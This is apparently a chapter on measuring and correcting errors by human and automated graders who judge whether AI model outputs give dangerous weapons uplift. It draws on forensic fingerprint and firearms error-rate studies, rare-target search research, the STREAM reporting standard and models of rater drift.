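Suppose two graders each miss 10% of dangerous outputs, and the team treats an output as dangerous if either grader flags it. The team then misses only the dangerous outputs that both graders miss. If their errors are independent, that is 10% of 10%, or 1% of dangerous outputs.

Now suppose the second grader can see the first verdict and copies it half the time. Out of 1,000 dangerous outputs, the first grader misses 100. The second copies 50 of those mistakes, judges the other 50 independently and misses five of them. Together they miss 55, or 5.5%. In general, if each grader's miss rate is *m* and the second copies the first with probability *c*, the share that both miss is

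$$m\,[c + (1 - c)\,m]$$

Copying also makes the graders look more reliable. Two independent graders would agree on 82% of these dangerous outputs. With copying, the graders would agree on 91% but miss more than five times as many. High agreement is therefore reassuring only if the graders worked separately.

Adding a second grader produces more false alarms. A grader who wrongly flags 5% of 980 safe outputs produces 49 false alarms, while two such graders working independently would produce about 96. The team therefore needs a way to settle disagreements. The FBI has the two examiners exchange notes and discuss the case, but the Inspector General's office had suggested sending disputed cases to new examiners, so that nobody could talk a colleague into agreeing. For weapons grading, a blinded third grader is the better choice when the output could affect a release. Whichever method it uses,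 the team should keep the original verdicts, because they show where the rubric is unclear.

Blinding stops graders from copying one another, but it can't make their errors fully independent, because some outputs are difficult for everyone. Suppose each grader misses 55% of the hardest tenth of dangerous outputs and 5% of the rest, or 10% overall. Two perfectly blinded graders would then both miss about 3.3% of the outputs, more than three times the 1% expected if their errors were independent. The Madrid print may have been a similarly hard case, since it misled four experienced examiners. A second grader from a different background may help more than one with the same training. For a long protocol, a team could pair a subject specialist with someone who has taught beginners in a laboratory.

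## Measuring how often graders are wrong

Blinding makes agreement between graders more meaningful, but to measure how often graders miss something, a team needs items whose correct grade is already known. Forensic scientists have long used tests like this.

### Testing fingerprint examiners

In a black-box study, researchers give experts cases whose answers only the researchers know, then count the errors. The US Department of Justice's Office of Justice Programs explains that such a study treats education, experience, technology and procedure as a single unit and looks only at the experts' conclusions. It can show how often experts are wrong, but it can't show why they are wrong.

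The first large study of this kind was *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), by the FBI and Noblis, a non-profit research organisation. It tested 169 working examiners with a median of ten years' experience. Each examiner compared about 100 pairs of prints and could declare a match, rule one out, or call the comparison inconclusive. To make the non-matching pairs difficult, the researchers searched for similar prints in an FBI database of more than 58 million people.

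Fingerprint examiners declared a false match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons between different fingers, or 0.1%. But they wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same finger. About 85% of examiners made this mistake at least once, although 65% of participants said they knew of no such mistake in their own work since training. In casework, nobody tells an examiner about a missed match. A weapons grader gets even less feedback, so experience alone is unlikely to reveal a high miss rate.

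Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 of these examiners about seven months later. Each examiner unknowingly compared 25 pairs from the first round again. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the verdicts that changed became inconclusive. They repeated none of four false matches and 30% of their wrong exclusions.

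A newer study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), tested 156 examiners on look-alikes from the FBI's current, larger database. The examiners declared false matches in 0.2% of non-matching pairs and missed 4.2% of matching ones. The 4.2% is a share of all matching pairs, including those with prints that examiners thought too poor to compare. Excluding those prints, as the earlier study's 7.5% does, the newer miss rate is about 5%.

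When one examiner in the newer study wrongly excluded a match, a different examiner made the same mistake 15% of the time. In the 2012 retest, examiners repeated their own wrong exclusions twice as often. The figures come from different studies, but they suggest that a second person catches more misses than the same person looking again.

### Errors concentrated in a few people

In the newer fingerprint study, a single participant made most of the false matches. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) found a similar pattern among firearms examiners in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*. In their study, 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons, judging whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The researchers chose guns and ammunition likely to leave confusing marks.

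| Study | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, 2011 | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Fingerprints, 2025 | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Palm prints | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Bullets | 0.66% | 2.87% |
| Cartridge cases | 0.93% | 1.87% |

The palm-print figures come from a study of 226 examiners that Bécue and Champod describe in their review for Interpol.

Of the 173 firearms examiners, 109 made no errors. According to an earlier report on the same data, *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021), 13 examiners made 54 of the 112 errors, and six of them made 33. Bad luck can't explain the worst results. One examiner declared a match for 4 of 18 non-matching sets of bullets. An examiner with the average error rate would do that about seven times in a million.

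Neither years of experience nor type of training predicted who made errors, so a weapons-evaluation team probably can't identify its weak graders from their CVs. It has to test them individually. An average error rate from another panel is a poor guide to the error rate of a panel of three.

Difficulty also varies between items. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* (Kellman, Mnookin and colleagues, 2014) argues that one overall error rate is too coarse, because some comparisons are far easier than others. It also warns that larger databases contain more convincing look-alikes. AI outputs may become harder to grade in a similar way, as better models write wrong answers that are harder to tell from right ones. A grader's error rate on last year's outputs could understate their error rate on this year's.

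### How to count "inconclusive"

The low error rates for firearms examiners depend on how researchers treat inconclusive verdicts. Examiners called 65% of the non-matching bullet comparisons and 51% of the non-matching cartridge-case comparisons inconclusive. Monson and colleagues kept these verdicts in the total but did not count them as errors. Other choices produce very different rates from the same raw counts:

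| Error | Inconclusives kept in the total, not counted as errors | Inconclusives dropped | Inconclusives counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches, bullets | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66% |
| Missed matches, bullets | 2.9% | 3.7% | 23% |
| False matches, cartridge cases | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51% |
| Missed matches, cartridge cases | 1.8% | 2.3% | 26% |

Each choice has defenders. In 2016, the US president's science advisers recommended dropping inconclusives. Some researchers want to count an inconclusive as an error when the evidence was good enough for a definite answer, which would require a panel or some other standard for judging the evidence. Others say an inconclusive is neither right nor wrong, because it makes no claim about where the item came from.

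The same dispute arose over handwriting. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that leaving inconclusive answers in the total had lowered the false-match rate in a study by Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues from 3.6% to 3.1%. They responded in *Reply to Kukucka* (2022) that they had published the rate he preferred alongside others, and that they hadn't counted inconclusive answers as correct.

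Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, show why no pair of error rates is enough to judge a method. A method that calls every item inconclusive and a method that gets every item right both have false-match and missed-match rates of zero. Swofford and colleagues recommend publishing the full table, with the share of matching and non-matching items that received each verdict. This seems clearly right, since readers can use the table to calculate whichever rate they prefer, but can't reconstruct it from the rates alone.

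The full table also shows that an inconclusive verdict in the firearms study was evidence of a non-match, even though the examiner had not reached that conclusion. Examiners gave this verdict to 20% of matching bullet sets and 65% of non-matching ones, so it was about three times as likely when the bullets came from different guns.

Weapons graders need a "can't tell" option too, because they would guess if forced to give a verdict on an output outside their field. As with an automated judge's missing verdicts, the team shouldn't count outputs marked "can't tell" as safe, and should send them to another expert. The team can also use known-answer items to check whether graders say "can't tell" more often about dangerous outputs than about safe ones. If so, the team should review the outputs marked "can't tell" first.

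### Missing answers and volunteers

Examiners in black-box studies often skip items or drop out. Khan and Carriquiry reanalysed the palm-print study in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* (2023). In the data used to calculate the rate of false matches, 44% of participants had answered nothing, and the rest had left 37% of their items unanswered. If examiners skip the items they would have got wrong, the published error rate will be too low.

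Khan and Carriquiry estimated that error rates reported as low as 0.4% could be at least 8.4%. Treating inconclusive answers as missing raised the figure to over 28%. These estimates depend on assumptions about the missing answers, and they don't present their models as a final solution. The wide range mainly shows how little anyone can conclude when so many answers are missing. Evaluation teams therefore have good reason to record each item a grader skips or returns unfinished.

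Most participants are also volunteers. In the firearms study, 256 examiners expressed interest, but only those willing to do a lot of extra work took part. Volunteers may well be better than their colleagues, as critics often assume, but the 72 people who took the fingerprint retest had missed 8.8% of matches in the first round, compared with 6.4% for those who didn't return. A company testing its own graders can avoid the problem by testing all of them.

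*Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024), by a group of statisticians, concludes that grave design flaws invalidate every study it reviewed. Quigley-McBride and Blackall accept that fingerprint examiners can be very accurate, but note that the field has no standard method, so its error rates describe an undefined mix of approaches. In weapons grading, an error rate measured with one rubric may likewise not hold for another.

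### Tests that look like ordinary work

Forensic laboratories routinely give their examiners proficiency tests, but the examiners usually know they are being tested. An outside vendor prepares the material, which often arrives in different packaging from real evidence and tends to be easier. A blind proficiency test looks like an ordinary case. The Houston Forensic Science Center began adding mock firearms cases to its examiners' normal work in December 2015. By June 2021, examiners had finished 51 of them with no wrong matches or exclusions, but they had called about 40% of comparisons inconclusive even though a definite answer existed.

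Examiners sometimes realised that a case was a test, so the laboratory could study how this affected their verdicts. Nicholas Scurich, Peter Stout and colleagues published the results in 2025. Across 529 comparisons, examiners gave an inconclusive verdict 39% of the time when they hadn't spotted the test and 56% when they had. Undark (2026) quotes the paper's explanation that examiners "can avoid risking an error on a test item by calling inconclusive".

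In the Houston comparison, nobody randomly chose which tests the examiners would recognise, and poorly made test items may have been both easier to spot and harder to judge. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, the median examiner reported inconclusive verdicts in about 20% of casework, far below the rates for non-matching items in the 2022 firearms study. Some of that gap must come from the different mix of cases, since the median examiner also reported a match in 65% of casework.

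Blind testing is hard to organise with physical evidence. Monson and colleagues rejected it partly because test bullets could get mixed up with real evidence, and partly because they needed the examiners' informed consent. The FBI and Noblis thought it more practical where casework is fully electronic. AI outputs are already text in a queue, so an evaluation team can insert test items much more easily than a crime laboratory can. The team can handle consent by telling graders when they start that some items will be tests, without saying which. Dror's fingerprint examiners had agreed to something similar.

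### Which error examiners try to avoid

Fingerprint examiners in the 2011 study missed matches about 50 times as often as they declared false ones, partly because the matching pairs included more poor-quality prints. The researchers also point to a culture that treats a false match as the more serious error, since it can send an innocent person to prison. In a separate survey, 183 forensic examiners estimated that false positives were rarer than false negatives because their fields tried harder to prevent them.

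In *The Neglected Error*, Cuellar (2024) checked 28 validity studies of firearms examination and found that only 45% reported both the false-match rate and the missed-match rate. Some did not separate the two kinds of error, and others reported no errors. Cuellar points out that an examiner who ruled out a match every time would have a false-match rate of zero but would be useless.

Missing a dangerous output is usually a worse error than raising a false alarm, so a team that borrows forensic methods should have its graders flag outputs more readily than forensic examiners declare matches. If graders with the fingerprint examiners' error rates read 1,000 outputs, of which 20 were dangerous, they would miss about 1.5 dangerous outputs and raise about 1.5 false alarms. Equally skilled graders who leaned just as far toward flagging would miss a dangerous output only once in about 34 such batches,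 but would raise about 74 false alarms in each. Real graders will probably make more of both errors, but they face a similar trade-off.

How far to lean depends on the costs. If a miss costs *C<sub>m</sub>* and a false alarm costs *C<sub>f</sub>*, a grader should flag an output whenever the probability that it is dangerous is above

$$\frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, graders should flag any answer that they think has more than a 1/51 chance, or about 2%, of being harmful. A grader who is 90% sure that an answer is harmless should therefore still flag it. Few people would do this without instruction, because being 90% sure feels like a reason to pass an answer.

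The simplest solution is to ask graders for a probability and let the team set the threshold. Graders then judge the evidence, and the team decides how much each kind of error matters. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* makes a related argument that forensic examiners should at least disclose when they change their threshold to suit a case. Evaluation teams should likewise publish their threshold, because readers can't interpret the number of flags without it.

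### Why people overlook rare things

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and other colleagues later found a similar effect among newly trained US airport screeners.

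People who rarely find anything miss more, partly because they start to give up sooner and demand stronger evidence before saying that something is there. Some misses may just be slips, where a person used to pressing "no" presses it by mistake. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their last answer, the increase in misses almost disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that it persisted in harder searches even when people could correct their mistakes.

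A grader who spends an hour on each long protocol is less likely to stop early or press the wrong button than someone glancing at a picture of a suitcase. The grader could still demand stronger evidence before calling an answer dangerous, especially after passing 200 in a row. This risk is greatest when people check outputs that an automated judge has already passed, since only a handful among thousands may be dangerous.

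Airports counter the problem by planting targets. Their X-ray machines can add the image of a weapon to the picture of a real bag, then show screeners whether they spotted it. In another of Wolfe's experiments, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people stay alert in later searches where targets were rare.

An evaluation team could do the same by planting dangerous outputs among the ones it grades. If a batch of 1,000 contains 10 dangerous outputs, adding 100 planted ones raises the base rate from 1% to 10%. Graders would have 10% more to read and would probably raise more false alarms, because graders who expect to find something will flag more.

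Dangerous items should also be as common in the test set as in the real work. If a team tests its graders on a set that is half dangerous and then gives them a batch that is 1% dangerous, the test may seriously understate how much they will miss. In Wolfe's experiment, the miss rate was more than four times as high when targets were rare. The team should either mix the test items into the real batch or keep the base rate the same in both.

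### Building known-answer items

Fingerprint researchers know the right answer because they collected the prints. An evaluation team can't check a weapons protocol by carrying it out, so it has to establish the correct grade in other ways.

1. **Start with a harmless procedure that people have already carried out.** The team knows that the original works. It then makes a second version with one fatal mistake, such as calibrating a pH meter after taking the measurement. A grader who gives both versions the same score has missed the mistake. This tests the grader's care and use of the rubric, though not their knowledge of weapons.

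2. **Break real outputs, but don't repair them.** For tests on actual weapons material, the team can take an output it already holds and introduce a mistake that stops it from working. That gives it a known-safe item that looks dangerous. Making a dangerous item by correcting a faulty output would create the very thing the team is trying to contain.

3. **Let experts establish which existing outputs are dangerous.** Several experts who won't be grading should judge each output separately, without seeing one another's verdicts. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of good practice in which two microbiologists write a rubric, two others check it, and the team discards five questions on which they disagree.

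4. **Keep the items on which experts disagree.** If a team throws out every disputed item, the ones left will be easy and its graders will look too accurate. The disputed items can't measure errors, but they can show how graders handle borderline cases, where a release decision is hardest.

5. **Vary the difficulty and the tone.** The set should include dangerous answers wrapped in safety warnings and useless ones that sound alarming. Otherwise, a grader could do well by reacting to the tone.

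6. **Make the items look ordinary.** They should have the same format and length as real outputs and appear at unpredictable times. After the work is finished, the team can ask graders which items they thought were tests, then analyse those separately, as the Houston researchers did.

Expert consensus is the weakest part of this method. Ulery and colleagues treat examiners' collective judgement as the best available guide to whether a print contains enough information for a verdict, but not as the truth about whose finger left it. A panel of weapons experts can share a false belief, and a grader who correctly disagrees would then appear to be wrong. When a good grader disagrees with the answer key, the team should recheck the key before marking the grader down.

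### How many items it takes

Suppose a grader has a miss rate of *p* and reads *n* planted dangerous items. The probability of missing none of them is

$$(1-p)^n$$

To be 95% confident that a grader's miss rate is below 1%, a team needs enough items that a grader who misses 1% of them on average would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score. Solving 0.99<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 and rounding up gives 299 items. As a shortcut, if a grader misses none of *n* items, the true miss rate is probably below 3/*n*.

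| Planted dangerous items, none missed | Miss rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

If a grader misses one item, establishing the 1% bound takes 473 items instead of 299. Even a grader who misses only one dangerous output in 200 has just a 22% chance of grading 300 of them without a miss, so failing the test doesn't prove that a grader's miss rate is above 1%.

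The time needed is a bigger obstacle. At the 1.47 hours per answer that Li and colleagues reported, grading 300 answers would take each grader about 440 hours, or 11 working weeks. Few specialists could spare that much time, and each would have to read a lot of extra hazardous text. For long protocols, a team might settle for 59 answers per grader, which takes about 87 hours and can rule out a miss rate above 5%. Grading the full 300 is more realistic for short answers when graders only have to decide whether the model complied.

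Dividing the items among graders saves time but makes weak graders hard to detect. If ten graders read 30 items each and nobody misses anything, the group's average miss rate is probably below 1%. But a grader who misses 5% of dangerous outputs has a 21% chance of a perfect score on 30 items. This is a serious weakness because the forensic studies found errors concentrated in a few people.

The calculation is also valid only if the items are independent and resemble the real outputs. Three hundred small variations on ten protocols provide little more information than the ten originals. The team needs known-safe items as well, because a grader who flags everything would otherwise pass the test.

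### What developers disclose

STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria, several of which cover grading. A developer that uses human graders should report their qualifications and any institutional affiliation, describe the instructions and rubric, and say whether the grading was blinded and whether agreement between graders was high. To get full credit, it must also report how many graders there were, how it recruited them, how many read each item, how it settled disagreements, and an agreement statistic.

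Under STREAM, a developer that uses an automated judge should identify the model, describe the rubric and how the judge applied it, and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or another judge. Full credit also requires details of any modifications, an example prompt, the number of times the judge scored each answer, how the developer combined those scores, and a measure of agreement. But a developer that never validated its judge can still get full credit on that point by briefly explaining why. STREAM is meant to assess reporting and not the quality of the test, so a high score doesn't guarantee a reliable judge.

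STREAM asks about agreement between graders but not about their error rate on known-answer items. In one of its model answers, a developer excludes the 7% of responses on which three graders still disagreed after discussion. Disclosing this is good practice, but excluding the responses creates the same problem as dropping inconclusive fingerprints, because the excluded responses may include the most worrying ones. STREAM's first version also covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and does not fully cover uplift trials or expert red-teaming, where human judgement matters most.

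Compliance with STREAM was patchy in the one detailed check so far. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, and the companies had a chance to object. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question and stating what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

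Individual tests did worse than these combined figures. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biological-risk questions. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

Missing details can change how a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

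All three reports came out before STREAM, so they don't show whether developers have since followed it. Reed and colleagues thought reports were becoming more detailed. A developer could add the missing information about grader error in one small table showing how many known-dangerous and known-safe items its graders flagged, passed or could not decide on.

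## Detecting and correcting drift in graders' standards

Drift is a change over time in a grader's severity or in how the grader reads the rubric. A grader who did well on known-answer items in March may be grading to a different standard by November. Drift does the most damage when a developer compares a new model with an old one, because the two sets of grades usually come from different months and a change in the graders looks the same as a change in the model.

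### Forms of drift

Graders can become harsher or more lenient with everything they read, perhaps partly because repeated exposure dulls their reactions. They can also move toward the middle of the scale, giving 1s where they once gave 0s and 3s where they once gave 4s. This barely changes the average score but makes the most dangerous outputs harder to pick out. After seeing many answers, they can interpret the criteria differently, so that a "critical gap" means a larger gap than it did at first. They can also tire during a shift and check fewer facts in the last protocol of the day than in the first.

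When graders' standards drift, most of the verdicts they reverse on a second reading change in the same direction, or their scores bunch together. Graders with steady standards also reverse some verdicts, as fingerprint examiners do, but these ordinary inconsistencies roughly cancel out.

Exam studies mostly compare days or years, so they reveal little about whether graders tire during a shift. A team can easily check for this by putting outputs in random order and recording the time of each verdict. If scores tend to fall between the first hour and the last, differences between the outputs are unlikely to be the reason.

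### What studies of exam marking found

Most research on drift comes from exam marking, in which many people score essays against a common rubric. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, review earlier studies, most of which covered only three to seven days. Congdon and McQueen (2000) found differences between days of 0.14 of a score point, or 24% of a standard deviation for a candidate of average ability. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, studied the 2002 Advanced Placement (AP) exam in English literature and found that markers changed in both their severity and how they used the scale. But Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found no drift, even though their most lenient markers scored almost 4 points higher on average than their most severe ones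 on a 30-point scale. A large gap between graders can therefore stay constant, which makes it much easier to correct.

Zupanc and Štrumbelj analysed the scores that 221 markers gave to 38,910 essays from a Slovenian school-leaving exam between 2010 and 2014, and found no discernible drift in severity or reliability. However, their method could not have detected a change that all the markers shared, because they analysed each year separately and assumed that the markers' biases cancelled out within the year. If every marker had become two points stricter in 2013, the model's estimates of that year's essay quality would have been two points too low.

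In *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination*, Lamprianou, Tsagari and Kyriakou (2020) studied the marking of the writing paper in a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Markers' estimated biases in different years were only moderately correlated (0.37 to 0.55), partly because the estimates were noisy. The researchers concluded that individual markers were not stable, which makes it difficult to predict a marker's severity from one year to the next.

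The practical effect of drift varies a lot, and even a small shift matters for results close to a cut-off. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes essay markers who became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. This drift changed students' results by less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432–582 points. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* used samples of about 1,200 and 2,000 students from consecutive years of a statewide exam, and had the first year's tests rescored in the second. Correcting the writing scores for the markers' severity changed which students counted as proficient.

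### A model that separates the grader from the output

Exam researchers often use the many-facet Rasch model to separate the quality of an essay from the severity of its marker. Applied to dangerous outputs, it predicts the log-odds of a score over the one below it, meaning the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_j - \beta_i - \beta_r - d_k$$

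- *P<sub>k</sub>* is the probability that the grader gives the output a score of *k*.
- *θ<sub>j</sub>* is the hazard level of output *j*, which is what the team wants to know.
- *β<sub>i</sub>* is the difficulty of item *i*, the task that the model was answering. A task with a demanding checklist produces fewer high scores, whoever grades it.
- *β<sub>r</sub>* is the severity of grader *r*.
- *d<sub>k</sub>* is the step threshold, or how much harder it is to reach score *k* from the score below. Going from 3 to 4 may take much more than going from 1 to 2.

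The sign of severity is easy to get wrong. In this formula, a severe grader is less likely to give high scores, which is harsh on a student in an exam but lenient towards an AI model on a scale where high scores mean more danger. A higher *β<sub>r</sub>* therefore means fewer flags.

A yes-or-no verdict has only one step, so the right-hand side becomes a single number, the net hazard *x*, and the probability of a flag is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>). Suppose every output from an old model has a net hazard of 1.0, so graders flag 73% of them. By the time a new model arrives, the graders have become more lenient, which the formula represents as a 0.5 increase in their severity. The new model's outputs are just as dangerous, but their net hazard is now 0.5 and graders flag only 62%. In a batch of 200, that is 124 flags instead of 146, which makes the new model look about 15% safer.

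The same shift has a smaller effect on the flag rate for clear cases:

| Net hazard before the shift | Flagged before | Flagged after severity rises by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 95% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 62% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 38% |
| −3.0 | 5% | 3% |

### Letting severity change over time

The basic model gives each grader one fixed severity. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, lets it change from one period to the next:

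$$\beta_{r,t} \sim N(\beta_{r,t-1},\ \sigma_r)$$

A grader's severity each day equals the previous day's plus a random change, and *σ<sub>r</sub>* is the typical size of that grader's changes. "Markov" means that today's value depends directly only on yesterday's. A grader may read too few outputs in a day for a reliable estimate of that day's severity, so it helps to also use data from the surrounding days.

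In Uto's simulations, this cut the average error in estimated severity from 0.244 to 0.165. With only two graders per essay, the error fell from 0.401 to 0.277. The improvement with sparse data matters for weapons grading because few teams can have every expert read every output.

Uto also had ten people grade 134 student essays over four days. Six had stable or nearly stable severity. Five more graders followed instructions to grade in a biased way, three of them by drifting, and the model recovered all three patterns. One of the ordinary graders had a *σ<sub>r</sub>* of 0.37, higher than the 0.33 of the person told to become steadily more lenient. The ordinary grader's severity rose by 0.38 between the second and third days. This equals about 0.65 on the scale used above, because Uto multiplies the right-hand side of the formula by 1.7, and it is more than the shift in the worked example.

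The method can also estimate separate step thresholds for each grader. It correctly identified a grader who had been told to give mostly 2s, 3s and 4s on a five-point scale, and whose severity barely changed. But it holds the thresholds fixed over time, so it isn't designed to detect a grader who starts avoiding the extremes halfway through.

Because the model is Bayesian, it starts from an assumption about how much graders usually drift. In Uto's tests with few graders per essay, assuming very little drift hid real changes, and assuming a lot made steady graders look erratic. A three-person panel would have the same problem, so a team should check whether its conclusions change under a different starting assumption.

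### When all graders drift together

The formula uses only the difference between hazard and severity. If every grader's severity and the hazard of every output they read that month both rise by 0.5, the predicted scores stay the same. So if a team grades only the old model's outputs in spring and only the new model's in autumn, it can't tell from the scores alone whether the graders or the outputs changed. In Uto's experiment, each grader read the essays in a different random order, so some people read a given essay on the first day and others on the last. Comparing those scores can reveal a change in severity even if all the graders share it.

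Graders' standards do sometimes drift together. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of fixed model versions. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, and for the same pair it rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3%.

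Changes in the prompts or the website did not explain the rise. It also appeared among returning voters, whom Chen and colleagues tracked by network address, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. Voters had become stricter about which answers were acceptable, but in 2024, when they did choose between two answers, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

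As AI models improve, weapons graders' standards could drift in the same way. The top of Anthropic's uplift scale requires "rare insight", and an insight that seemed rare in 2024 may seem routine in 2026. The same answer would then get a lower score, and the model would look safer. Trained graders would probably drift more slowly than Arena's voters, who are untrained volunteers without a rubric. The Arena data also can't show whether voters raised their standards or just noticed more flaws.

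### Criteria that change as people read

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine industry practitioners as they graded a language model's attempts to extract names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two people at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. One of them also gave some bad grades only to stay consistent with earlier ones.

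People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Their study suggests that more time might not solve the problem, because people keep adapting their criteria to what the model produces. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that both experts and lay users added criteria after seeing outputs, but it questions how much of this was refinement and how much was a reaction to the particular examples.

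These participants were choosing their own criteria, so the findings apply more directly to writing a rubric than to using a finished one. Still, graders using a finished weapons rubric could drift in a similar way. For example, the rubric might require every quantity in a protocol to be correct. After reading fifty protocols with one small error each, graders may start to forgive a single error and give later protocols higher danger scores than they gave the early ones.

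Never changing the rubric would prevent this, but it would also preserve mistakes that graders notice only while grading, so it is better to try the rubric on a pilot batch first. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted everyone to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. After the pilot, the team can freeze the wording and give it a version number. If it later has to change a criterion, it should regrade the earlier outputs under the new version, or at least those close to the danger threshold.

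### When an update changes the judge

An automated judge can change suddenly when its provider updates the underlying model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each.

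These changes need different fixes. If a judge's scores have all moved by a similar amount, the team can recalibrate it. If the order of the items has changed, no formula based on the old scores can restore the original order, so the team has to rescore the items or keep using the old version of the judge. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score is useless for that task. Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 test calls on fixed items to find out which problem a new version has before it scores anything important.

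A small test can still understate how much a judge's decisions change when its model is replaced. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the two versions put 12.5% of the 48 test items on opposite sides of the cut-off, but 33% of the larger pool. A judge that nobody has updated can also start to agree less with people because the cases it receives have changed. *PromptOps* (2026) warns that rewriting the judge's prompt to fix such errors can cause new ones on cases it used to handle well.

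### Remedies, in the order to try them

The first step is to have graders regrade anchor items, which are old outputs with agreed grades, mixed into their current work. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007) used benchmark essays as anchors in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*. Because the anchors never change, a steady shift in their scores must come from the graders, even if the graders all shift together.

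In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested the same idea on an automated judge that had been replaced by a slightly more lenient model. With 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five ordinary items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one check for every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Repeating a common test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

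People can't regrade nearly as many anchors as a machine can. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 73% to 62% in the worked example, one grader would need to regrade about 290 anchors, which would take some 430 hours at the pace of Li, Xiong and colleagues' experts. If ten graders' standards all shifted together, about 29 anchors each would be enough. Fewer anchors may be needed if graders give scores on a scale, which carry more information than yes-or-no verdicts, but a small panel can realistically detect only large drift. Graders may also remember distinctive anchors, so the team should rotate them.

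A team's choice of anchors can make a steady grader seem to drift. Suppose a grader with steady standards flags half of all outputs and, on a second reading, reverses 10% of the flags and 10% of the passes. If the team has the grader reread 80 flagged outputs and 20 passed ones, the grader will, on average, remove 8 flags and add 2. The grader seems more lenient only because most of the sample had been flagged. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show that the usual tests produce this kind of error. They recommend having two people score some items at the start. The team can then group the items by first score and check, within each group, whether later graders differ from the original second scorers.

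Anchors also can't settle the right grade when the threat changes. If someone publishes a missing step, an answer that once added a lot now adds little, and a good grader should lower its net-new score. If a rare piece of equipment becomes cheap, the same answer becomes easier to use. A team that keeps the anchors' old grades will mistake these correct changes for drift. To avoid this, the team should date each anchor's grade, have experts review it regularly, and include some harmless procedures, such as the pH calibration, whose correct steps don't depend on current threats. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting one measure against a fixed standard and another against the current one, which would suit weapons grading.

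The next remedy is to mix old and new models' outputs in one blinded batch. Drift that affects both models' grades then largely cancels out of the comparison, as a judge's constant error does. The Arena results support this, since the ranking held steady while the standard for an acceptable answer moved. Chen and colleagues also used other models' pairs to estimate the monthly drift and subtracted it from each model's own results, which reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. But mixing can't show whether either model is above an absolute danger threshold.

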